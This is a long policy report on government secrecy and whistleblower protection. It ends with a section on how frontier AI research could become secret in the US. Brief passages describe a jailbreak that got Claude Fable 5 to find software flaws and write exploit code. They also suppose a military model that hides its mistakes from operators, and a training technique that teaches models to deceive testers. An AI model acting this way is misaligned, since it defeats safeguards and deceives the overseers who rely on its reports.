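In Australia, officials who exposed serious misconduct have gone on trial. David McBride, an army lawyer, gave the national broadcaster ABC documents that it used for a 2017 series on alleged unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan. Police raided the ABC's Sydney headquarters in June 2019, and prosecutors later dropped the case against the reporter. In 2020 an official inquiry found credible evidence that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people. McBride was still sentenced to five years and eight months in prison in 2024, after the judge refused to let him argue that his duty to the public outweighed his orders. By his own account, he leaked the documents because he believed commanders were investigating soldiers too readily, so the ABC's story differed from the warning he had meant to give.

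An Australian intelligence officer known as Witness K used the official channel. He told the inspector-general about an operation to bug Timor-Leste's government during talks over oil and gas, and received permission to consult a lawyer, Bernard Collaery. Using an independent channel did not protect either man from prosecution once the matter went beyond the inspector-general, and both were charged in 2018. Witness K pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence, and the government dropped Collaery's case in 2022.

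Canada's public interest defence looks the most useful as written. An intelligence officer must usually go first to a senior official and then to the review agency, and may disclose if neither responds in reasonable time. A court then weighs the public interest. But the disclosure must concern a crime, so the defence would not help the engineer with a lawful but dangerous hacking tool. No court appears to have accepted the defence yet.

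### European and international standards

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose rulings bind Britain, Sweden and Germany, has developed a more general test. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), a press officer had lost his job for giving a newspaper letters that showed a politician leaning on prosecutors. The court ruled in his favour after considering six points:

- whether he had another effective way to raise the matter
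- the public interest in the information
- whether it was authentic
- the damage done by disclosure, weighed against that interest
- his motives
- the severity of the punishment

In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights applied the test to a leak from an intelligence agency. Constantin Bucur had noticed what looked like illegal tapping of journalists' and politicians' telephones. He told his superiors and a member of the parliamentary committee responsible for the agency, and the committee member advised him to go public. He played some recordings at a press conference and received a two-year suspended sentence. The court held that Romania had violated his rights. It criticized the Romanian judges for never examining whether the material deserved to be secret, or whether the public interest outweighed the harm.

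That criticism is in tension with *Shayler*, which the Lords decided six years before *Guja*. The British judges relied on channels that formally existed, whereas the Strasbourg court asks whether a channel would have worked. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), about leaked tax files, the Strasbourg court added that the public interest can extend to conduct that is lawful but open to criticism. This could help someone warning of a danger that breaks no law, though the court has yet to apply it to a military secret. The court's rulings also come slowly. Bucur held his press conference in 1996 and did not win his case until 2013.

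The Tshwane Principles go further but are not legally binding. Civil society groups and academic centres drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts, and published them in June 2013, a week after the first Snowden story. Under the principles, governments should never punish people outside public service merely for receiving or publishing secrets. Officials should have independent bodies to complain to, and a public-interest defence even when they do not meet every condition for protection. Unlike most national secrecy laws, the principles list dangers to public health, safety and the environment separately from crimes.

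### Does stronger protection cost security?

There is no good evidence either way, because no study has reliably compared the security damage from leaks in countries with stronger and weaker protection. Such a study would be difficult because governments keep most damage assessments secret, serious leaks are rare, and countries with few secrets or small intelligence services have less to lose. Canada's defence has hardly been used, so its record is not evidence that it is safe.

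Sweden provides mixed evidence on whether allies will accept legal protection for sources. NATO admitted it in 2024 with that protection largely intact, so its allies evidently considered the risk tolerable. But in 2023 Sweden had made it a crime to reveal secrets if doing so seriously damages its relations with other states or international organizations, partly to reassure the countries that share intelligence with it. The 2023 law excuses disclosures that are justifiable in the circumstances, but courts have not yet established how much that exception covers.

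## How much is overclassified, and how long do secret harms take to surface?

The US government last published a count of its classification decisions for fiscal 2017. Agencies reported 58,501 original decisions that year and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to use. A year later ISOO called reforming its data collection a "multi-year project". Its latest annual report, for fiscal 2024, still has no totals.

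### What the counts show

The older figures below come from ISOO's *2001 annual report* and, for 2015, from the National Coalition for History.

| Fiscal year | People who could classify originally | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 4,132 | 260,678 | 32.8 million |
| 2015 | – | 53,425 | 52.8 million |
| 2017 | – | 58,501 | 49 million |
| 2024 | 1,661 | Not published | Not published |

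Between 2001 and 2017, original classification decisions, which create new secrets, fell by more than three quarters, while derivative decisions, which copy existing markings, rose by half. Some of the copying may just be email. Inspectors from the Information Security Oversight Office visited an agency that had reported hundreds of classified documents in fiscal 2024 and found that most were replies and forwards.

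Cost figures are no better. In fiscal 2017 the government spent an estimated $18.39 billion on the classification system, and private companies spent another $1.49 billion. Reported agency spending on clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024, but ISOO cannot tell whether spending changed or only the accounting did. Official counts from the late 2010s showed that roughly four million people were eligible to see classified information, but not how many knew any particular secret.

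Agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification in 2024. Automated review may help. The State Department had used AI to review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June of that year. But releases can stall because the National Archives must send records back to the agency that wrote them, and that agency may refer parts to several others. A summary of what presidents' daily briefings contained about al-Qaeda before the 9/11 attacks came out on the attacks' 25th anniversary, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026). The board had asked for such records for nearly two decades.

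### How much needs no protection?

Overclassification means classifying information that does not need protection, or at a higher level or for longer than it needs. Officials have offered very different estimates of how common it is:

- William Florence, a retired Air Force security official, told Congress in 1971 that releasing at least 99.5 percent of classified documents could do no harm to defence.
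- The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan inquiry into government secrecy that reported in 1997, quoted a former National Security Council official who thought only about 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets.
- Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that the overclassified share might be as high as half.
- Thomas Kean, the chair of the 9/11 Commission, said the same year that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

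None of these people had checked a random sample of documents. Kean had read papers about one subject, after the attacks had made much of it public. It is also unclear what their percentages measure, since a report can contain one real secret and twenty harmless paragraphs. We can't tell from these estimates whether the true figure is nearer 50 percent or 90, but they do show that people who had spent years inside the system, with some reason to defend it, thought the problem was large.

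ISOO examined only 161 documents in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents had the wrong duration of classification. A missing source list doesn't mean that a document should have been public, so the 34 percent isn't an overclassification rate.

Better evidence comes from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, where members of the public can appeal after an agency refuses to declassify something or misses its deadline. The panel includes officials from the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office, who have no obvious bias towards openness. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the classification of seven, so the public gained new material from 79 percent of the documents.

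That rate does not apply to classified documents in general. LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports that a small group of researchers and historians files most of the appeals. Experienced requesters are likely to choose refusals that look weak, and they also tend to want old records. One set released in 2024 concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and papers that need no protection after 63 years may have needed it at the time. The rate is also biased in the other direction, because agencies release the easiest material themselves and it never reaches the panel. Still, the results show that agencies often withhold information that the government's own reviewers consider safe to release.

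The panel is too slow to help with a warning. It had about 1,200 appeals waiting in 2024. That year it received 34 new ones, decided 14 and closed 44 for other reasons, so at that pace it would need fifty years to clear the backlog. More than half the cases are there because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under a notice ISOO (2026) issued in August, the panel can send these cases back, which gives an agency that has already failed to answer within a year another year to do so. The notice also requires agencies to update their classification guides to match the panel's rulings, which could do more good than deciding appeals one at a time.

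### Why officials classify too much

An official who fails to mark a real secret can lose a clearance or a job, and in a bad case a source may die, but one who marks a harmless memo Secret usually loses nothing. The Obama administration's order also allows penalties for deliberate overclassification, but agencies rarely impose them. Copying the marking from an earlier document is quick, while challenging it takes time and annoys colleagues. In fiscal 2024, only one challenge from an insider, at the NSA, reached the appeals panel, which upheld the agency's decision.

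Caution in classifying is partly reasonable, because a reviewer can later release an overclassified memo but nobody can take back a leaked name. Late release works well enough for historians, but a warning may be useless by then.

Secrecy also gives officials an advantage over rivals. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired the 1997 commission, said agencies hoarded secrets as assets and traded them only for other agencies' secrets. An agency with exclusive information is harder to contradict in a meeting and harder for Congress to question. The commission wanted Congress to set classification rules by law and require a demonstrable need for each classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute says this advice was largely ignored. It also wants fines for leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification.

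Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, after the 9/11 Commission found that excessive secrecy kept agencies from sharing intelligence. The act required training, allowed managers to consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses, and required inspectors general to review their agencies twice by 2016. It created no penalty for overclassifying. The inspectors general found marking errors, gaps in training and some overclassified documents. Original classification decisions fell sharply in the following years, but the act may have contributed little to the decline, because Obama's order had separately required agencies to review their classification guides.

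The training requirement has not worked everywhere. In 2024 ISOO found that one agency's course for derivative classifiers left out part of the list of prohibited reasons for classifying, which includes hiding lawbreaking and avoiding embarrassment. At another agency, none of the employees interviewed knew that the classification guide existed.

### The Reynolds case

On 6 October 1948, an Air Force B-29 that was testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

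The Air Force refused to give the widows the report. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, told the court that the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission. The trial judge offered to read the report privately and decide whether the widows could see it. The government would not show it to him either, so he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It recognized a state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a "reasonable danger" that producing it would expose military secrets. The head of the department must claim the privilege personally. A judge decides whether the claim is justified, but should not insist on seeing the document if the circumstances show such a danger. The justices did not read the accident report. They noted that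 the government had offered to let the surviving crew testify, so the widows had another way to make their case. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. Judith Palya Loether, who was a baby when her father died in the crash, bought a copy online in 2000. The investigators had found that the aircraft was unsafe because the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own orders required. The crew had made mistakes, and nobody had properly briefed the civilians on emergency procedures. The report contained almost nothing about the secret equipment.

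The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. They lost in 2005, when an appeals court reasoned that Finletter could have been protecting details of the mission and of the B-29 bomber, which was still in service in the early 1950s. That is possible, so the government may not have lied outright. But a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have removed the few sensitive details and given the widows the rest.

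Courts still follow *Reynolds*. In 2022 the Supreme Court applied the privilege to information about a CIA prison in Poland that newspapers and a European court had already described. When someone sues to expose a danger, the government can withhold the evidence that would prove negligence, and the judge may never see it.

### The attack that did not happen

Secrecy did more damage in the Gulf of Tonkin incident. North Vietnamese boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, in bad weather, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. Within hours the commander on the scene, John Herrick, warned that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that day. Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on 7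 August, with only two senators voting against it.

The administration relied heavily on intercepted North Vietnamese messages. Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, reviewed the agency's files and concluded in a classified journal in 2001 that there had been no second attack. By his account, the NSA had left about 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of its reports. The North Vietnamese navy had spent that night salvaging boats damaged on 2 August. The few intercepts that seemed to describe an attack contained serious errors, and one translation had joined two unrelated messages. Hanyok blamed mid-level officials who had made a mistake and then covered it up, and he did not think politicians had ordered any of this.

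Hanyok's article stayed secret for four more years. In October 2005 the *New York Times* reported that NSA officials had held it back because they feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify invading Iraq. The agency said it had wanted to give the public more context. It released the article about a month later.

In 1964 the government had a sound reason to protect the intercepts, because publishing them would have shown North Vietnam which messages the Americans could read. But Herrick's doubts involved no codebreaking, so senators could have heard them before they voted.

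### Disclosure lags compared

A disclosure lag is the time between when a secret harm starts and when the public learns of it. The table compares the American and British cases.

| Secret | Harm begins | First known objection or warning | Public learns | Government admits | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium injections | April 1945 | 1947, to the secrecy | November 1993 (outline in 1986) | December 1993 | 48 years |
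| Causes of the B-29 crash | October 1948 | Air Force investigators, soon afterwards | 2000 | 1990s, by declassifying the report | 51 years |
| Green Run | December 1949 | Hanford's manager, soon afterwards | February 1986 | February 1986 | 36 years |
| Full findings on the Windscale fire | October 1957 | Penney's inquiry, the same month | January 1988 | January 1988 | 30 years |
| Mistaken report of a second Tonkin attack | August 1964 | Herrick, within hours | Doubts by 1968, NSA history in 2005 | 2005 | 4 years to doubts, 41 to the history |
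| Johnson's Vietnam planning | 1964 | Ellsberg, by 1969 | June 1971 | Full study in 2011 | Almost 7 years |
| Telephone records programme | October 2001 | Roark, about 2002 | June 2013 (unconfirmed report in 2006) | June 2013 | Almost 12 years |
| Leaked list of Afghans | February 2022 | A woman helping applicants, August 2023 | July 2025 | July 2025 | Almost 3½ years |

In half of these cases, an insider wrote down the problem within months, but the document wasn't published until decades later. Better ways of noticing danger would therefore have done little to shorten the delay in those cases.

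The more recent lags are shorter partly because recent harms with long lags have not surfaced yet. A harm that began in 2010 and takes 48 years to surface will not appear in any such table until 2058. The table also omits secrets that never come out, and its eight cases are not a random sample of those that did, because people remember the famous ones.

### What shortens a lag

Secret harms tend to surface sooner when the victims are visible. News of radiation sickness in Hiroshima reached a British newspaper within a month because a reporter could walk into a hospital and see the patients. The British government could hardly have hidden the Windscale fire while banning milk across 200 square miles. The people injected with plutonium, by contrast, did not know they were victims. But visibility is not enough. The Reynolds widows knew what they had lost and which document they wanted, and two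 courts sided with them, yet the causes of the crash took longer to surface than anything else in the table.

How soon a secret harm surfaces depends less on how many people work on a programme than on what they know. Nearly half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project, but few could have explained what it was for. Someone who understands the danger and has no stake in the programme is much more likely to speak out, but clearance and need-to-know rules tend to exclude such people.

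Portable documents have probably made the biggest difference since the 1960s. A reporter can check a document, whereas an official's account from memory is easy to deny. Ellsberg spent many nights copying 7,000 pages, while Snowden used automated tools to copy far more with much less effort. But computers also record who opened which file, so sources are now easier to catch.

Fixed deadlines release secret records without anyone taking a risk. Penney's report on Windscale became public under the thirty-year rule, without a leak or lawsuit. The rule's weakness is the long delay.

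### Can a formula predict when a secret leaks?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how quickly a large secret comes out. He wanted to show that too many people would have to keep quiet about a faked moon landing or an invented climate crisis, but the same calculation applies to a secret government programme.

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in any given year, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so in a year is

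φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treated φ as a steady yearly rate of exposure. The probability L that the secret is out after t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

This version applies only if the number of insiders stays constant. In Grimes's original equation for a changing number, the chance that a secret had ever come out could fall as insiders died, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by replacing the product φt with an integral that adds up the risk over time, which leaves the constant case unchanged.

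Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | Insiders assumed | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, the NSA's collection of internet messages | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee, where doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
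| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Take a programme with 5,000 insiders and the lowest of these rates. The yearly rate φ comes to about 0.020, so over three years φt is 0.061 and the chance of exposure is about 6 percent. The same calculation for a larger programme, and for the highest rate, gives these results:

| Insiders | Chance of exposure in three years, lowest rate | Highest rate |
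| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 6 percent | 88 percent |
| 100,000 | 63 percent | 95 percent |

The formula caps the three-year figure at 95 percent, however many insiders there are, because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Using the sum of the individual risks, N times p, in place of φ would raise the figure for the larger programme from 63 to 71 percent at the lowest rate, and to practically 100 percent at the highest.

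The data are a bigger problem than the algebra. The leak rate is estimated from three secrets that all came out, which tends to make secrets look leakier than they are. Grimes acknowledged this and argued that his other choices pushed the estimate the opposite way. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the NSA. If only 300 of them knew about it, the leak rate would be a hundred times higher. Nobody knows how large either error is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model again but reused the lowest rate, so it is not an independent test.

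Tuskegee is also an odd case to use, because the researchers published results in medical journals for decades. In that time, no reader both objected and could get the press interested, which undermines Grimes's assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. A Cleveland newspaper described Los Alamos in 1944, and nobody followed up the story. *USA Today* reported the telephone programme in 2006, but it continued for years. British reporters learned of the Afghan list in August 2023, but a court order kept the story out of the news until July 2025.

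Insiders also differ in how likely they are to leak. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which holds that people are more likely to expose a secret when they risk little and gain a lot by doing so. Long prison sentences and computer logs raise the risk, so a leak rate drawn from the FBI laboratory of the 1990s may not apply to a classified programme now. For a danger that would do its harm within three years, the model's estimate of the chance that one of 5,000 insiders leaks in time ranges from 6 to 88 percent, which is too wide to help anyone decide whether to rely on leaks as a safeguard.

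## How could frontier AI become secret without nationalization?

Frontier AI companies already keep much about their models secret, but as trade secrets. An employee who tells a reporter that a model is dangerous may be fired or sued, but would not normally be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. The US government could make it a crime to disclose some of this information without owning any part of the companies. Existing law gives it six ways to do so, though some are a poor fit, and Congress could create a seventh.

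| Route | Trigger | Who decides | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | How to challenge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | The government owns, commissioned or controls the information | An official with classification authority | Mainly cleared staff and contractors | Ten years per count under the Espionage Act | Ask the agency, then appeal to an interagency panel |
| Patent secrecy order | A patent application | The head of an interested agency | The inventor and others who know of the order | Two years, and loss of the patent | Appeal to the Commerce Secretary |
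| Restricted Data | The information comes into existence | Congress, by definition; the Energy Department can release it | Everyone | Life | Ask the Energy Department to declassify, or fight a case in court |
| Export controls | A published rule or a private letter | The Commerce Department | Anyone supplying the item | 20 years and $1 million | Apply for a licence; courts have little power to review |
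| Defense Production Act and procurement | A presidential order or a contract dispute | The president or the Defense Secretary | The company | One year under the act; loss of government business | Sue |
| Voluntary agreement | The company's consent | The company and the agency | The company and, through their contracts, its staff | Lawsuits, dismissal or new controls | Renegotiate or withdraw |
| New statute | Whatever Congress defines | An agency Congress chooses | Possibly everyone | Whatever Congress sets | Argue that it is unconstitutional |

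### Classified contracts

The Obama administration's order defines control over information as an agency's authority to regulate access to it. A company that trains a model with its own money has given no agency that authority, even if it sells subscriptions to civil servants. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". That limit does not protect a study of how models find flaws in software, which is basic research but clearly relates to national security.

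A company's work usually becomes secret through a government contract. The agency attaches a list of the facts it considers secret, and the company's engineers get clearances and sign the usual lifelong nondisclosure agreement. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so several leading companies have reason to employ cleared staff.

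An engineer adapting a model for a classified military network might find that it hides its mistakes from operators. The agency can classify that finding. If she finds the same behavior in the commercial version, she may say so, but she would have to convince security officers that she had not drawn on the classified work, so it is safer to send them her draft and wait. An uncleared colleague could publish the same result without asking anyone. A reporter who heard about it could also publish, with the same protections and risks as for any other leak.

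### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if an agency head decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent for as long as security requires (Federal Register, 2025). The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Each order lasts a year, and the government can keep renewing it.

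The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The Patent Office issued 356 that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, gives the latest figure, 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Eighteen orders that year applied to inventors with no government ties. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) called these "John Doe" orders constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private person's speech in advance. It also noted that the government had not released its current criteria, so outsiders could not tell how broad the orders were.

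Publicity has helped get a secrecy order lifted at least once. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device he designed. He and his university protested, and the government lifted the order within months.

A patent secrecy order could cover a new training method, but a company can avoid that risk by not applying for a patent, and AI companies often keep their methods as trade secrets anyway. An employee under an order could still report that a model had misbehaved, as long as the report did not explain the invention.

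### Nuclear knowledge in AI models

Restricted Data covers a narrow subject, but a general-purpose model may be able to answer questions about it. If a tester asks a model to design part of a warhead and the answer is right, that answer is arguably Restricted Data as soon as it appears, even if the model assembled it from public sources as Howard Morland did in 1979. The tester could not safely publish the transcript and, without a clearance, might be unable to check whether the answer was right.

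Anthropic has left the testing of its models' knowledge of nuclear weapons to the government. Since 2024 it has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency gives the company only summary measures and guidance, and the company does not publish the results. An outside physicist therefore cannot check whether the tests were hard enough or whether the company drew the right conclusion from them. This secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the questions a model answered correctly would itself teach weapon design.

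Some warnings would remain possible. An employee could say that the company had released a model before the tests were finished, or had ignored the agency's advice, because neither statement contains weapons data. An employee with a clearance would still be wise to ask a lawyer first.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Export-control law restricts the supply of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. It also covers giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can impose controls by publishing a rule or by privately sending one company an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security, officials had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China.

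On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence to supply either model to any destination, or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

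Foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff lost access too. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

#### The stated reason

Press accounts of the letter differ. News Times, carrying a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), from Reuters, reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named the kind of risk the regulations require without giving evidence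 that these models posed it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details.

The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. The less capable models it tested found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including some of its own older and smaller ones, reproduced the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

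A senior administration official defended the decision by blaming the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)). Without seeing that assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew something that Anthropic did not.

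#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries.

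Mayer Brown saw three problems:

- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (Weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.)
- Customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
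- The regulation concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners from everywhere.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless found the authority plausible but the facts murky. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replied that Lutnick had targeted the models themselves and had not said which controlled items their answers would help build.

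No court settled whether the department had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, made that argument among others when it sued on 23 June, but it dropped the case once access returned. Legion might have struggled to get a ruling even if the shutdown had lasted, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office). Kessler said in July that other departments review licences but do not necessarily review is-informed letters.

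#### The withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and also let Anthropic's foreign staff use it. He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

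#### What people could still say

Lutnick's order restricted access to the models but not speech about their risks. Anthropic publicly criticized it within hours, security experts attacked it in an open letter, and reporters quoted the order's text. Export regulations generally exempt published information and fundamental research, so a paper describing the jailbreak would probably not have needed a licence.

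Losing access can still prevent a warning, because people cannot report dangers in a model they cannot test. For two weeks, neither Anthropic's foreign employees nor outside researchers of any nationality could examine Mythos 5. But the episode also began with a successful warning. Within three days of the release, Amazon's finding had reached officials who could act on it, faster than any warning in the historical cases.

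Is-informed letters are private, and when Just Security wrote about this one, the government had not published the order or its reasons. People learned of it because Anthropic announced it and a popular product stopped working. If the government had ordered a company to withhold an unreleased model, no customers would have lost access, and the public might not have found out. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

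### The Pentagon's leverage

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and demand information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report on large training runs. In their 2025 study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, Mark and Scher doubt that the act could support a ban on publishing research or releasing model weights. Congress wrote the act to secure scarce supplies, and weights are not scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. No court tested Biden's use of the act before President Trump revoked the order.

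The act's secrecy rules apply mainly to officials. They make it a crime for officials to publish confidential business information collected under the act, so an official who spotted a danger in a company's report might have to keep quiet. The company's staff would face no new restriction.

The Pentagon has more power as a customer. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to label it a "supply chain risk", which would keep military contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. He chose the label, and Anthropic sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures after finding that the government had probably punished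 the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

None of this made anything secret, and Anthropic argued its case publicly throughout. The effect on other companies is harder to judge. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that OpenAI, Google and others stayed largely quiet while seeking their own deals with the security establishment. They had commercial reasons to do that anyway. But a company with a large Pentagon contract now knows what it could lose in a public quarrel, and it may prefer to raise a safety concern privately or not at all.

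### Voluntary agreements

When Lutnick lifted the export controls, he cited three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to inform it of malicious activity. The company also promised to show government partners its threat reports, which describe how people misuse its models, before publishing them.

Advance notice gives officials time to object, though not a veto. Anthropic would have to weigh their objections knowing that the government could reimpose the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the Spencer Fane lawyers who had represented Legion, points out that the government has set no criteria for reimposing them and offers no hearing or appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. So an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic has agreed to keep anything from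 the public. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request.

These arrangements may become common, because a June 2026 executive order invites companies to give the government early access to their models. Governments can get such access without private terms. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, a published law that specifies when officials may demand information about a model or test it.

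A company binds its staff to its promise through their employment contracts. Breaking such a contract is not espionage, but the threat of losing money can also keep people quiet. In 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the publicity. A reporter who obtains a document protected only by an employment contract can generally publish it, which makes this kind of secrecy less durable than classification.

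### A new law on AI research

Mark and Scher conclude that no existing authority lets an agency classify privately produced AI research. Courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and the Supreme Court relied on that principle in 2022 to strike down a climate regulation. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready model. Congress could define a category of dangerous research, make it secret regardless of who produced it, and give an agency the job of releasing research that no longer needed protection.

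A statute restricting publication of "dangerous methods" would be meant to protect the public. A published method for building a more capable or more dangerous system could help terrorists or hostile governments, and nobody can recall a paper from the internet. But a warning may contain the same information. If a researcher finds that a common training technique teaches models to deceive their testers, other companies need to hear about it urgently, but a malicious reader could learn from the same paper how to train a deceptive model. The statute could easily cover such warnings too.

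Public consultation might not reveal the problem. According to Mark and Scher, an ordinary major regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 in public comment, and up to 90 more in a final review. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval, with listed steps totaling 268 days. Mark and Scher think this is too slow for AI and want Congress to waive much of the process. Rules on military matters are already exempt from public comment. Speed matters if the danger is close, but the comment period also lets outside scientists point out that a definition would stop them from publishing warnings.

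#### Prior restraint

The main constitutional obstacle is the rule against prior restraint. Mark and Scher argue that an order enforcing such a classification scheme against a private researcher would be a classic prior restraint, because it would ban publication outright instead of licensing it. The government would have to pass the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case. In the *Progressive* case, the government could at least point to the damage nuclear weapons had already done. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers, and that a court would want hard evidence rather than predictions.

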